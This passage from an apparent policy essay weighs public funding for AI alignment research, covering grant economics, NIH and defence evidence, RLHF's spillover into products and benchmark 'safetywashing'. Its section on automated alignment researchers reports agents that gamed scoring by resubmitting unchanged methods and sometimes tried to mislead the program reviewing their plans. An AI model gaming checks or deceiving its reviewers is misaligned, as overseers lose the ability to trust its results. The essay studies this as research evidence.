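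For alignment research, the lack of a permanent director may be a bigger problem than the White House's involvement. CAISI would have to hire specialists who can judge proposals before it could run a fund like the Alignment Project, and an office that lost two directors in a year isn't an attractive employer. A $10 million grant programme would also cost as much as everything the centre does now.

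The end of public reports also matters. A government can have good reasons to keep a test result confidential, for example if it reveals how to get dangerous help from a model, but alignment research does the most good when it is published. Grants to universities would be safer than research inside CAISI, since academics expect to publish. Officials could still steer the grants away from unwelcome subjects, such as evidence that a favoured company's product is unsafe, and this would be hard to detect if they gave the instructions informally.

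Congress could avoid most of these problems by giving the research money to NSF or DARPA and leaving CAISI to advise on what to study, as it does in AI Forge. It could also add requirements for publication and an independent selection panel to any of the bills that would authorise the centre.

CAISSI does need research on how to test AI agents for safety, because its own work depends on such tests. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely an AI agent acts, even when it only books a flight. Testers used to check whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass that check despite making a serious mistake, such as giving the traveller's card details to the wrong website, so testers have to examine every step. Better methods would help CAISSI directly and would also be useful to alignment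 researchers.

### The Genesis Mission for scale

The federal government is willing to spend far more on other AI research. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established in November 2025, the Department of Energy and other agencies use AI to speed up science. Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reported in July 2026 that agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it. MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative* describes the defence contribution, which includes computing for biosecurity that should receive $150 million in fiscal year 2027 alone. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists the latest large grants, for work such as modelling a fusion device and finding new ways to extract rare-earth elements.

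| Commitment | Sum | Compared with AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | Half |
| AI Forge | $40 million | – |
| 12 Genesis projects announced in October 2026 | $159 million | 4 times |
| Department of War's share of Genesis | $1.5 billion | 38 times |
| All federal commitments to Genesis | Over $5 billion | Over 125 times |

These sums cover different periods, and much of the Genesis money pays for supercomputers, data and instruments as well as researchers. Agencies also may not spend all of that money, because the mission's appropriations are in dispute. Even if they spent only a tenth of it, Genesis would be more than 12 times as large as AI Forge.

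The size of Genesis makes it hard to argue that the federal government can't afford more than $40 million for alignment research. It doesn't show how much alignment research the government should fund, because a fusion experiment needs expensive equipment, while a good theoretical project may need only three people and some computing.

Genesis also shows that federal agencies can give out AI grants quickly. The Department of Energy invited applications in March 2026 and received more than 5,000. On 22 July it announced 278 awards, according to UW–Madison (2026). The university's five awards were worth $500,000 to $750,000 each for nine months' work. If the rest were similar, the department awarded between $140 million and $210 million about four months after asking for proposals. It had advantages that a new alignment programme would lack, including its national laboratories, a large staff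 of scientists and strong support from the White House.

Advocates could also ask for alignment research within Genesis itself. If AI systems will design experiments and interpret the results, scientists will need to know when the systems are wrong or have cheated, and laboratories will need to limit what an automated researcher can do with dangerous materials. AI Forge's guide lists both problems. Setting aside 1% of the Genesis commitments to work on them would provide $50 million, more than AI Forge's reported budget.

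## How much extra research the money would buy

If a government spent $100 million on alignment research, it would probably buy less than $100 million of extra research. Some grants would pay for projects that a foundation or company would have funded anyway, and some of the money would raise the pay of people who already do this work. Economists use "additionality" to mean the share of funded research that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and "crowding out" to mean public money displacing other spending or research.

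Displaced money can still fund alignment research. If AISI funds a project that Coefficient Giving was about to fund, the foundation can spend its money on the next project on its list, and the loss is only the difference in quality between the two projects. The loss is much larger if the foundation has run out of good alignment projects and gives the money to another cause. Public money can also attract private money, an effect economists call crowding in.

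Nobody appears to have measured how much grants increase the total amount of alignment research. Economists have measured this effect in medicine, energy and defence, with mixed results, but alignment only partly resembles each of these fields.

### Higher pay

Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so a sudden increase in government spending bids up the pay of a nearly fixed number of people. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found from US wage data that government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially that of physicists and aeronautical engineers, who did much of the defence work. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the research, mining and civil engineers got no such rise, which makes it less likely that all engineers' pay was going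 up for some other reason.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30–50% too high. If an estimate is 50% too high, the true effect is two thirds of it, so a third of the apparent extra research was higher pay for scientists. Companies that got no public money also had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research.

Alignment has few specialists too, but frontier developers already set pay across the AI industry, and $100 million a year would hardly change it. Programmers and mathematicians can also move into alignment faster than a university can train a physicist. At first, the bigger problem may be that grants can't match company salaries. According to The Counterfactual, a blog that argues for spending billions on AI safety campaigns, most senior researchers at companies developing AI capabilities earn $500,000 to $1 million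 a year.

Higher pay can also add research if it draws new people into a field, though they take time to arrive. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, Romer (2001) argued that the government should pay to train more scientists instead of only paying employers to hire them. For alignment, this would mean funding doctoral places and fellowships as well as projects.

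### Whether someone else would have paid

Comparing applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely lost can show what the grant changed, because the two groups should be almost alike. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) did this for small companies that applied to the US Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would get money. Winning an early-stage award, worth up to $150,000 by 2013, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% according to an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014). The effects were stronger for companies short of cash.

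In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department, Howell (2019) estimated that an early award increased a company's patents by about 250%, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. This is a surprisingly large effect for such a small grant. Howell couldn't tie the patents to the research the grant paid for, and the money may have worked mainly by keeping young companies going until they found investors. The effect shrank by about 20% with each award a company had already won, and a second-stage grant of up to $1 million achieved much less per dollar. Howell's later NBER overview, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, concludes that early grants didn't crowd out private capital on average, but that awards to larger companies that frequently win them seem to do so.

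A new non-profit laboratory without a track record resembles the young energy companies, so its first grant may pay for a lot of research that wouldn't otherwise happen. An established laboratory that several foundations want to support is more like the frequent winners, so a grant may add less. But the energy companies hoped to sell products, and public grants helped them attract private investors. Most alignment researchers at universities and non-profits have no product to sell, so a grant is less likely to bring them private investment.

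Comparing winners with losers can also exaggerate what a grant adds. If the winners hire people who would otherwise have worked for the losers, the gap between the two groups grows without any extra research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by counting company patents across whole areas of medical research. The NIH funds applications in order of their scores until the money runs out. Near the cut-off, about half the applications in any area should succeed. If an area has eight applications near the cut-off and six are funded instead of the expected four, it has received two extra grants by luck.

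Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate that an extra $10 million from the NIH led to 2.7 additional company patents, after allowing for any private work that the public money displaced. Half the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. NBER's summary of the research, *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, values the 2.7 patents at roughly $13.9 million to $30.2 million and reports little evidence that public funding displaced private research.

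The NIH results are probably the best evidence for university grants in alignment, because the agency mostly pays for basic research that scientists publish and companies use later. However, drug companies can make money from a new medical discovery, while an AI developer may ignore an alignment method that slows down its product. Patent counts would also miss most of what alignment researchers produce.

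Other NIH evidence is less encouraging. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) cites a comparison of scientists who narrowly won or lost NIH grants between 1980 and 2000. The winners published only slightly more than the losers, although the difference was larger for younger scientists. The losers may have found other funders. Applicants rejected by a government alignment fund could do the same, because philanthropies now give so much to alignment research.

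Defence research provides the strongest evidence of crowding in. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied industries across OECD countries and companies in France. It found that when governments spent 10% more on research in an industry or company, private research spending there rose by 5–6%. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, so the study used predicted changes in defence research budgets, which depend less on an industry's prospects.

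The dollar value of these percentages depends on how much companies already spend. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on research in an industry and companies spend $2 billion. An extra $100 million of public money is a 10% increase, and a 5% private response is worth another $100 million. If the companies spent only $200 million, the same response would be worth $10 million. Nobody outside the frontier developers knows what they spend on alignment, so the finding can't be used to forecast how much private spending alignment grants would prompt. It is most relevant to a programme such as AI Forge, since a defence contractor may invest its own money in technology it expects the armed forces to buy, whereas an academic studying the theory of superintelligent systems has no such customer.

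Who pays can matter even when the amount of research stays the same. Howell's overview describes a study of researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell. Many turned to private funders. They published less, and their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled, partly because companies want to own what they pay for. A public alignment grant that replaced a developer's money could therefore still be worthwhile if it made the results available to rival developers.

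### Persuading scientists to change subject

Governments might get more alignment research by attracting scientists from other subjects, but this is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) reached that conclusion by studying which scientists entered NIH competitions on specified topics. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), an LSE account written before the paper's final publication, Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million before changing the direction of their research by 30%. That is far more than an ordinary NIH grant or the limits at the Alignment Project (£1 million) and AI Forge ($1.5 million).

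A medical scientist with a laboratory full of specialised equipment probably has more to lose by changing subject than a theorist with a laptop. Some of the Alignment Project's winners also changed subject only slightly, for example by applying economic theory they already knew to AI systems. Young researchers have put less work into an old subject. Myers also found that competitions on specified topics attracted more productive scientists, a benefit that may outweigh the extra cost.

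The wording of a call for proposals affects who applies. Howell's overview compares two kinds of US Air Force competition for small companies. In one, the Air Force specified in detail the technology it wanted, and winning had no measurable effect on whether the military adopted a company's technology or whether the company raised venture capital or patented more. In the other, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need, and winning made all three more likely. The open competitions reached companies that had seldom worked for the military. A detailed list of challenges like AI Forge's makes projects easier to compare, but it may attract people who were already working on those challenges.

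### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

Between 1998 and 2003 Congress raised the NIH's yearly budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 76% after inflation. The budget then stopped growing, and by 2007 it was worth 6.6% less than in 2004. Freeman and Van Reenen couldn't find clear evidence that the doubling increased scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at its earlier rate. However, nobody knows what would have happened without the money, and paper counts don't measure quality.

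Senior scientists used much of the money to hire postdoctoral researchers, while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. When the budget stopped growing, the new researchers were competing for too few grants. Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate fell from 35% to 24% for experienced applicants and from 21% to 15% for first-time applicants. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that doubling the budget made some existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers.

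Freeman and Van Reenen explain the trouble with a formula that economists use for investment in machines:

*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − *δ*)*K*ₜ₋₁

*K* is the number of working scientists, *I* is the number who enter in a year, and *δ* is the share who leave each year. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 new ones a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 in two years, it would have to add 550 people in the first year and 575 in the second. After that it would need only 100 a year, and most of the new training places would no longer be needed. If the field grew over ten years instead, it would add between 150 and 195 people a year, and the drop at the end would be much smaller. Rapid growth is also wasteful because setting up five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as setting up one.

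Short programmes can cause similar damage on a smaller scale. *Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020) examines NIH-funded laboratories whose grants were renewed late. Over the two years around the delay, their monthly spending was more than 20% lower on average and more than 90% lower at the worst point, mainly because they paid staff less or employed fewer people. Laboratories with other grants coped better. An alignment team faces the same risk if it has one year of public money and no second round to apply to.

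Alignment research is a much smaller field than biomedicine, so in principle it could double without putting much strain on the supply of scientists. But philanthropies already expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. A large government programme starting at the same time would add to that increase, although it could help later by keeping its spending steady if the philanthropies cut theirs.

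### What $100 million might buy

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real programme. Suppose displacement wastes 25% of a $100 million budget and higher pay absorbs 20% of the rest. That leaves 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the budget, or $60 million, for extra research. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, including overheads and some computing, $60 million pays for 200 extra researcher-years.

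At $1 billion, the loss would probably be larger, because the programme would compete with foundations for more projects and push up pay further. The table's 60% figure for this budget is an assumption.

| | $100 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share lost to displacement and higher pay | 40% | 60% |
| Money that buys extra research | $60 million | $400 million |
| Extra researcher-years at $300,000 each | 200 | 1,333 |
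| Public spending per extra researcher-year | $500,000 | $750,000 |

Ten times the money buys fewer than seven times as many researcher-years. The last $900 million buys only 1,133 researcher-years at about $790,000 each, and a legislator deciding whether to expand a programme should look at that cost instead of the average. The result also depends on pay. If a programme hired people who cost $1 million a year, the first $60 million would buy only 60 researcher-years.

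The 40% could easily be too high or too low. Goolsbee's figures imply a loss of roughly a quarter to a third from higher pay alone. Azoulay and colleagues found little displacement, and Moretti and colleagues' results suggest that some public money attracts more private funding than it displaces.

Researcher-years measure effort, and extra effort may produce little progress. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, adding 200 people for a year to a field of 1,000 would increase that year's progress by about 10%, and adding 1,333 would increase it by 53%. This calculation treats all researchers as equally useful, but ten people who find out why a popular method can't work may contribute more than 200 who spend a year improving it.

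### Researchers, mentors, computing and models

The Counterfactual estimates that a few thousand people work on the risks of AI, and argues that the field can't absorb billions of dollars for research. The blog has a stake in this claim, since it advocates spending the billions on media and political campaigns. It also provides some evidence against the claim. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says that his team roughly tripled its staff and its grants in a year, and thinks the average impact of a dollar stayed about the same. If he is right, the foundation still had good projects to fund, but had been short of people to judge them. The blog estimates that the whole field has 30 to 60 grantmakers, and reports that three people at Coefficient Giving handled $140 million of technical grants in a year. A government programme would need more people with the same skills, and might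 hire them from the foundations.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for 60 grants, which shows that many researchers want public money for this work but not that the field could use ten times as much. At the average award of about £450,000, the 41 shortlisted proposals that AISI turned down would have cost about £18 million. That is a rough measure of how much more AISI could have spent well in that round. The true amount could be higher, because some good proposals may have failed at the first stage and more people might apply to a larger fund. It could also be lower, because many applicants had university posts and might have done similar work without the grant.

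AISI could estimate how much extra alignment research its grants produce by comparing the later work of shortlisted applicants who just missed out with that of applicants who just won, as Howell did for energy companies. With only 101 applicants on the shortlist, the comparison could detect only large differences, but it would be cheap and would give governments their first direct evidence on the question.

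New researchers also need someone to teach them which problems matter and how to tell when a promising result is an artefact. If one experienced researcher can supervise four newcomers, 200 newcomers need 50 supervisors, and 1,333 need more than 330. Supervising leaves experienced researchers less time for their own work. The NIH hired many junior scientists without a matching increase in laboratory heads, and an alignment programme that spent its money quickly could easily do the same.

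Money can buy computing, though a university group may need far more than a normal grant provides. A $300,000 researcher-year with $50,000 of computing might pay for experiments on small models, but not for training a large one. Access to frontier models is harder to buy, because a developer can refuse at any price to let outsiders see a model's activations. Doubling the number of researchers without securing that access would mostly produce more work on models that anyone can download.

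### Automated alignment researchers

If AI systems can do alignment research, a shortage of people may matter less. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026, tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. After another copy of Claude approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again.

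The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model behaved well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests for each problem using a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero for the whole problem. They disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

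The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour and did well on a test the agents hadn't seen. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the problems, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The volunteers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The volunteers also may not have been the best in the field. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the score and passed the checks on ability. For funders, a more useful finding is that agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

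Each agent also cost only about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers paid people. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips they used for training. At that rate, a government could buy about 25 million hours of model use for $100 million, though much of the money would go to the AI companies that sell it.

How much this would help depends on whether anyone can check the results. The Anthropic study used existing tests. Having a person spend an hour checking each of 150 methods, at $150 an hour, would cost $22,500, more than 20 times as much as the agents. No trusted test exists for many of the hardest problems, such as supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research on such problems could look convincing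 but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then release a misaligned system while believing they had aligned it. Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of Resolution's founders, co-wrote the paper.

Cheating would make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They caution that their agents made little effort to avoid detection, and that a system that pursued high scores more aggressively might tamper with the scoring.

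The study also shows why access matters. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's score on a set of simulated conversations to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72%. The test covered only the same ten problems, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last after further training on other tasks. Researchers outside Anthropic couldn't have run the experiment because they didn't have the unreleased model.

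So for problems with good tests, automation moves the bottleneck from people to computing. The shift may be smaller than 30-minute experiments on one chip suggest. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment will need far more computing and fewer attempts will fit into a week. Automation also makes some human work more valuable, particularly designing tests and looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described. Developers have good reason to run cheap agents on known problems themselves, so public money would probably add more if it were spent on designing and publishing tests.

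### Whether the results would come in time

Public money takes a long time to become research. The table compares three recent cases with a hypothetical new American programme that Congress approves on time for the budget year starting in October 2027. The last row assumes three months to write a call for proposals and six to choose the winners.

| Route | Time until researchers have a grant | Time until a one-year project ends |
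|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, from the first conversation | 6 weeks | About 14 months |
| Alignment Project, from its launch | Nearly 7 months | About 19 months |
| AI Forge, from the Action Plan's recommendation | More than 15 months | More than 27 months |
| New programme, from a request made in January 2027 | About 18 months | About 30 months, in mid-2029 |

The Alignment Project's figures leave out the time officials needed to win a budget before the launch. Doctoral students who started under the new programme in autumn 2028 would finish around 2033, and developers would need more time to apply anyone's results.

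Whether that is soon enough depends on which forecast is right. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and far surpassing people by the end of that year, although its authors' central estimates were somewhat later. On the scenario's schedule, the Alignment Project's one-year grants would finish in time to be of some use, AI Forge's would finish at about the last useful moment, and the new programme wouldn't yet have paid anyone.

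Other forecasts leave much more time. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That would be long enough to train several generations of doctoral students. But the researchers also gave a 10% chance of this by 2027, and a similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. AI has advanced quickly since 2023, so a survey today might well produce earlier dates.

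The two kinds of forecast favour different spending. If AI may surpass people within two or three years, a government should put more money into existing teams and programmes, and accept some of the waste that Freeman and Van Reenen found at the NIH. If it has twenty years, it should expand slowly and spend more on training. A legislator who doesn't know which forecast is right could top up existing grants immediately and fund new doctoral places at a steady rate. The budget could also let officials move money from salaries to computing without a new vote, in case automated researchers become good enough to use that computing before the students graduate.

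## Whether the money would also speed up AI capabilities

Alignment grants could pay for more research but also speed up AI capabilities, leaving researchers less time to do that research. This could happen through spillover, where a genuine alignment result makes AI systems more useful, so companies sell more of them and invest more in building the next ones. It could also happen through relabelling, where a group describes ordinary capabilities research as alignment to win a grant. The main evidence on spillover is the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The evidence on relabelling comes mostly from studies of safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models.

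### How an alignment method became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had two purposes from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues described a way to teach an AI system goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. They cited worries about systems whose objectives don't match human values, and expected that solving this problem would also "greatly expand the possible impact" of reinforcement learning.

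In their experiments, a person watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each clip a score. If the two scores are *A* and *B*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is:

*e*^*A* ÷ (*e*^*A* + *e*^*B*)

If the reward model gives two clips of behavior scores of 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. The researchers adjusted the model until its predictions fitted people's choices, and trained a simulated robot to earn high scores. The robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

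OpenAI's alignment team eventually produced something customers would like. Geoffrey Irving, later AISI's chief scientist, started a team there in 2018 to apply RLHF to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on example answers and rankings from about 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When a task required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 after similar training, and the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January.

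Anthropic also studied chatbots as alignment research. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed building a helpful, honest and harmless text assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) then reported that RLHF didn't compromise the abilities of large models. That finding made it easier to persuade companies to adopt the method, but the assistant built for alignment experiments was also very close to a product Anthropic could sell.

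### What its inventor and a critic think of the net effect

Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper, defended his work in a January 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solution and seen how it fails. Some methods that he thinks might align systems slightly smarter than people also build on RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

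In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that the effect was much larger. He thought ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research would have, because it raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano gave more weight to the convenient chat interface and the public's surprise at how good language models had become. He thought training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that others at OpenAI would have built RLHF or something equally good anyway.

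Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than about the conclusions. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted this and guessed that such an increase could bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks in total. Habryka thought each extra dollar would speed up AI three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building human-level AI.

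These figures are estimates, and Christiano was judging his own work. Both the harm and the benefit of that work depend largely on how soon somebody else would have developed RLHF. If another team would have done it within months, his research did little to speed up AI, but it also did little for alignment. When a commenter raised this point, Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters.

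### When a grant does more good than harm

More alignment research is clearly better if nothing changes the date when dangerous AI arrives. But as a reader of *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* pointed out, research can change that date. Suppose alignment researchers make progress at a rate of *r* a month, and a grant adds *G* to their progress but brings dangerous AI forward by *t* months. The grant helps only if:

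*G* > *r* × *t*

For example, dangerous AI might be 60 months away, with researchers completing one month's worth of alignment work each month. A grant pays for a better way to make AI agents follow instructions, which saves other researchers two months of work. It also makes agents much easier to sell, and the resulting investment brings dangerous AI forward by three months. When dangerous AI arrives, researchers have completed 57 + 2 = 59 months' worth of work instead of 60. The project looks successful to the funder because scores improved on tests of both alignment and ability, but the world is less prepared. If the project had brought dangerous AI forward by only one month, the total would have been 59 + 2 = 61.

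Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so losing a month at that stage may do more harm than losing one now. He also argues that holding back RLHF would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then increased investment more abruptly.

The rule that alignment progress grows with *T* × √*N* gives a rough limit on how much acceleration is acceptable. With 10% more researchers, progress rises by about 5%. If dangerous AI is ten years away, that gain would outweigh any speed-up of less than about five and a half months. If it is three years away, the limit is about seven weeks. Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT is below both limits. Habryka's multiplier would turn Christiano's one or two weeks from extra investment into three to ten weeks, which could be too much if time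 is short. Spillover therefore seems a stronger objection for people who expect dangerous AI soon.

### The Safetywashing study

Another reader of AE Studio's essay asked whether a government could tell if a company had described capabilities research as alignment research to get a subsidy. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can be difficult. It uses the term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, and suggests that some researchers do this to appeal to grantmakers. It examines whether common safety benchmarks make this possible, but doesn't count how often it happens.

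They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on 12 benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and mathematics. To calculate the scores, they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models tended to get safer scores.

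| Benchmark | What a safer score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user wants | −67% |
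| WMDP biosecurity questions | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could probably improve its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model, then report the improvement to a funder as progress on honesty.

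A high correlation doesn't prove that a particular project is capabilities research. The study compared different models, while a grant often pays for a change to one model. If a new method raises a model's TruthfulQA score from 50 to 70 and changes nothing else, it has made that model more truthful, even though larger models also tend to score well. Correlation also doesn't establish cause, because the companies with the most capable models may do the most safety training. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues warn. A test that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero.

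Their criticism of research on supervising advanced AI is also too broad. They found a correlation of 78% for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, which is unsurprising for a test of scientific knowledge. GPQA's creators wanted it used in experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. Such an experiment should measure how much the person's accuracy improves, which the model's own score can't show. The study also left out transparency and hidden triggers because they lacked well-established benchmarks, so it covers little of the interpretability and AI control research that governments now fund.

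### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer work partly supports these findings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to scores on other tests of the same concept. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour.

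One popular bias test seems to measure reasoning. It says that Maria and John go to the gym together, then asks which one is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. A grant that rewarded only a higher refusal score could therefore pay for a less useful model that was no better at recognising danger.

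Some tests of behaviour show almost no link with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' inclination to behave dangerously and found a correlation of only about 10% between general capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed how much such figures depend on the models and the scoring method. In one benchmark it examined, models read records of AI agents' work and judge whether each is unsafe. The ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 85% with a test of general knowledge across the first nine models, but only 16% across 20 models. On the benchmark's main score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models.

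*Safetywashing* used 26 chat models, so some of its correlations might also change with a different selection. Most benchmarks are a poor guide to how AI agents behave over a long task. Cheng Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 68% relied on single exchanges with a model. A funder could reasonably question an applicant about a high correlation, but shouldn't automatically reject a project because of one.

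### Conditions a funder could write into grants

The simplest precaution is to fund a narrow set of problems. Ren and colleagues recommend concentrating on those that will remain, or get worse, as models become more capable. The US National Science Foundation applied a similar rule, excluding projects that made a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance. But a narrow rule can exclude valuable research, and experts disagree about where to draw the line. Christiano wants more work on training AI systems to give correct answers that people can't easily check. Ren and colleagues argue that many of the methods developed for this purpose are in fact capabilities research.

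A funder could also require each team to show what its method adds beyond general capability. The team would train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one by ordinary methods and one by its own. If the model's honesty score rose from 60 to 72 with ordinary training and from 60 to 75 with the team's method, the team could claim an improvement of three points, not 15. Researchers have often abandoned voluntary rules of this kind, according to Ren and colleagues, but a funder could put the comparison in the contract. The comparison would roughly double the cost of training, though, and wouldn't suit theory or much interpretability research.

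This comparison could still miss spillover. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues had to change the training to reduce the drop. A grant condition that prohibited gains on such tests would have allowed the project, even though people much preferred InstructGPT's answers. A funder worried about spillover should therefore ask both whether a method would raise test scores and whether it would make a product more attractive.

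Outside reviewers could help answer that question. Ren and colleagues complain that work by well-known safety researchers often counts as safety research by default, so the reviewers should include people who understand capabilities research and have no ties to the applicants. Such people are scarce, and many work for AI developers. Reviewing would also take a lot of their time. If two reviewers had each spent a day on every one of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals, they would have needed 202 working days between them.

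Finally, a funder could delay publication of results that would mainly help developers build more capable systems, or let a team publish its safety findings without the full training method. This condition would probably do the most harm, because shared knowledge is the main economic reason for public funding. Other researchers couldn't check the work, academics would have less to publish, and any developer involved would gain an advantage over its competitors. Secrecy would also achieve little if rivals were about to make the same discovery. Christiano calls it "unrealistic and deeply unstable" to hope that nobody will use RLHF because nobody has thought of it. Delaying an occasional result by a few months is easier to justify than a general rule of secrecy.

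### Whether public budgets are too small to matter

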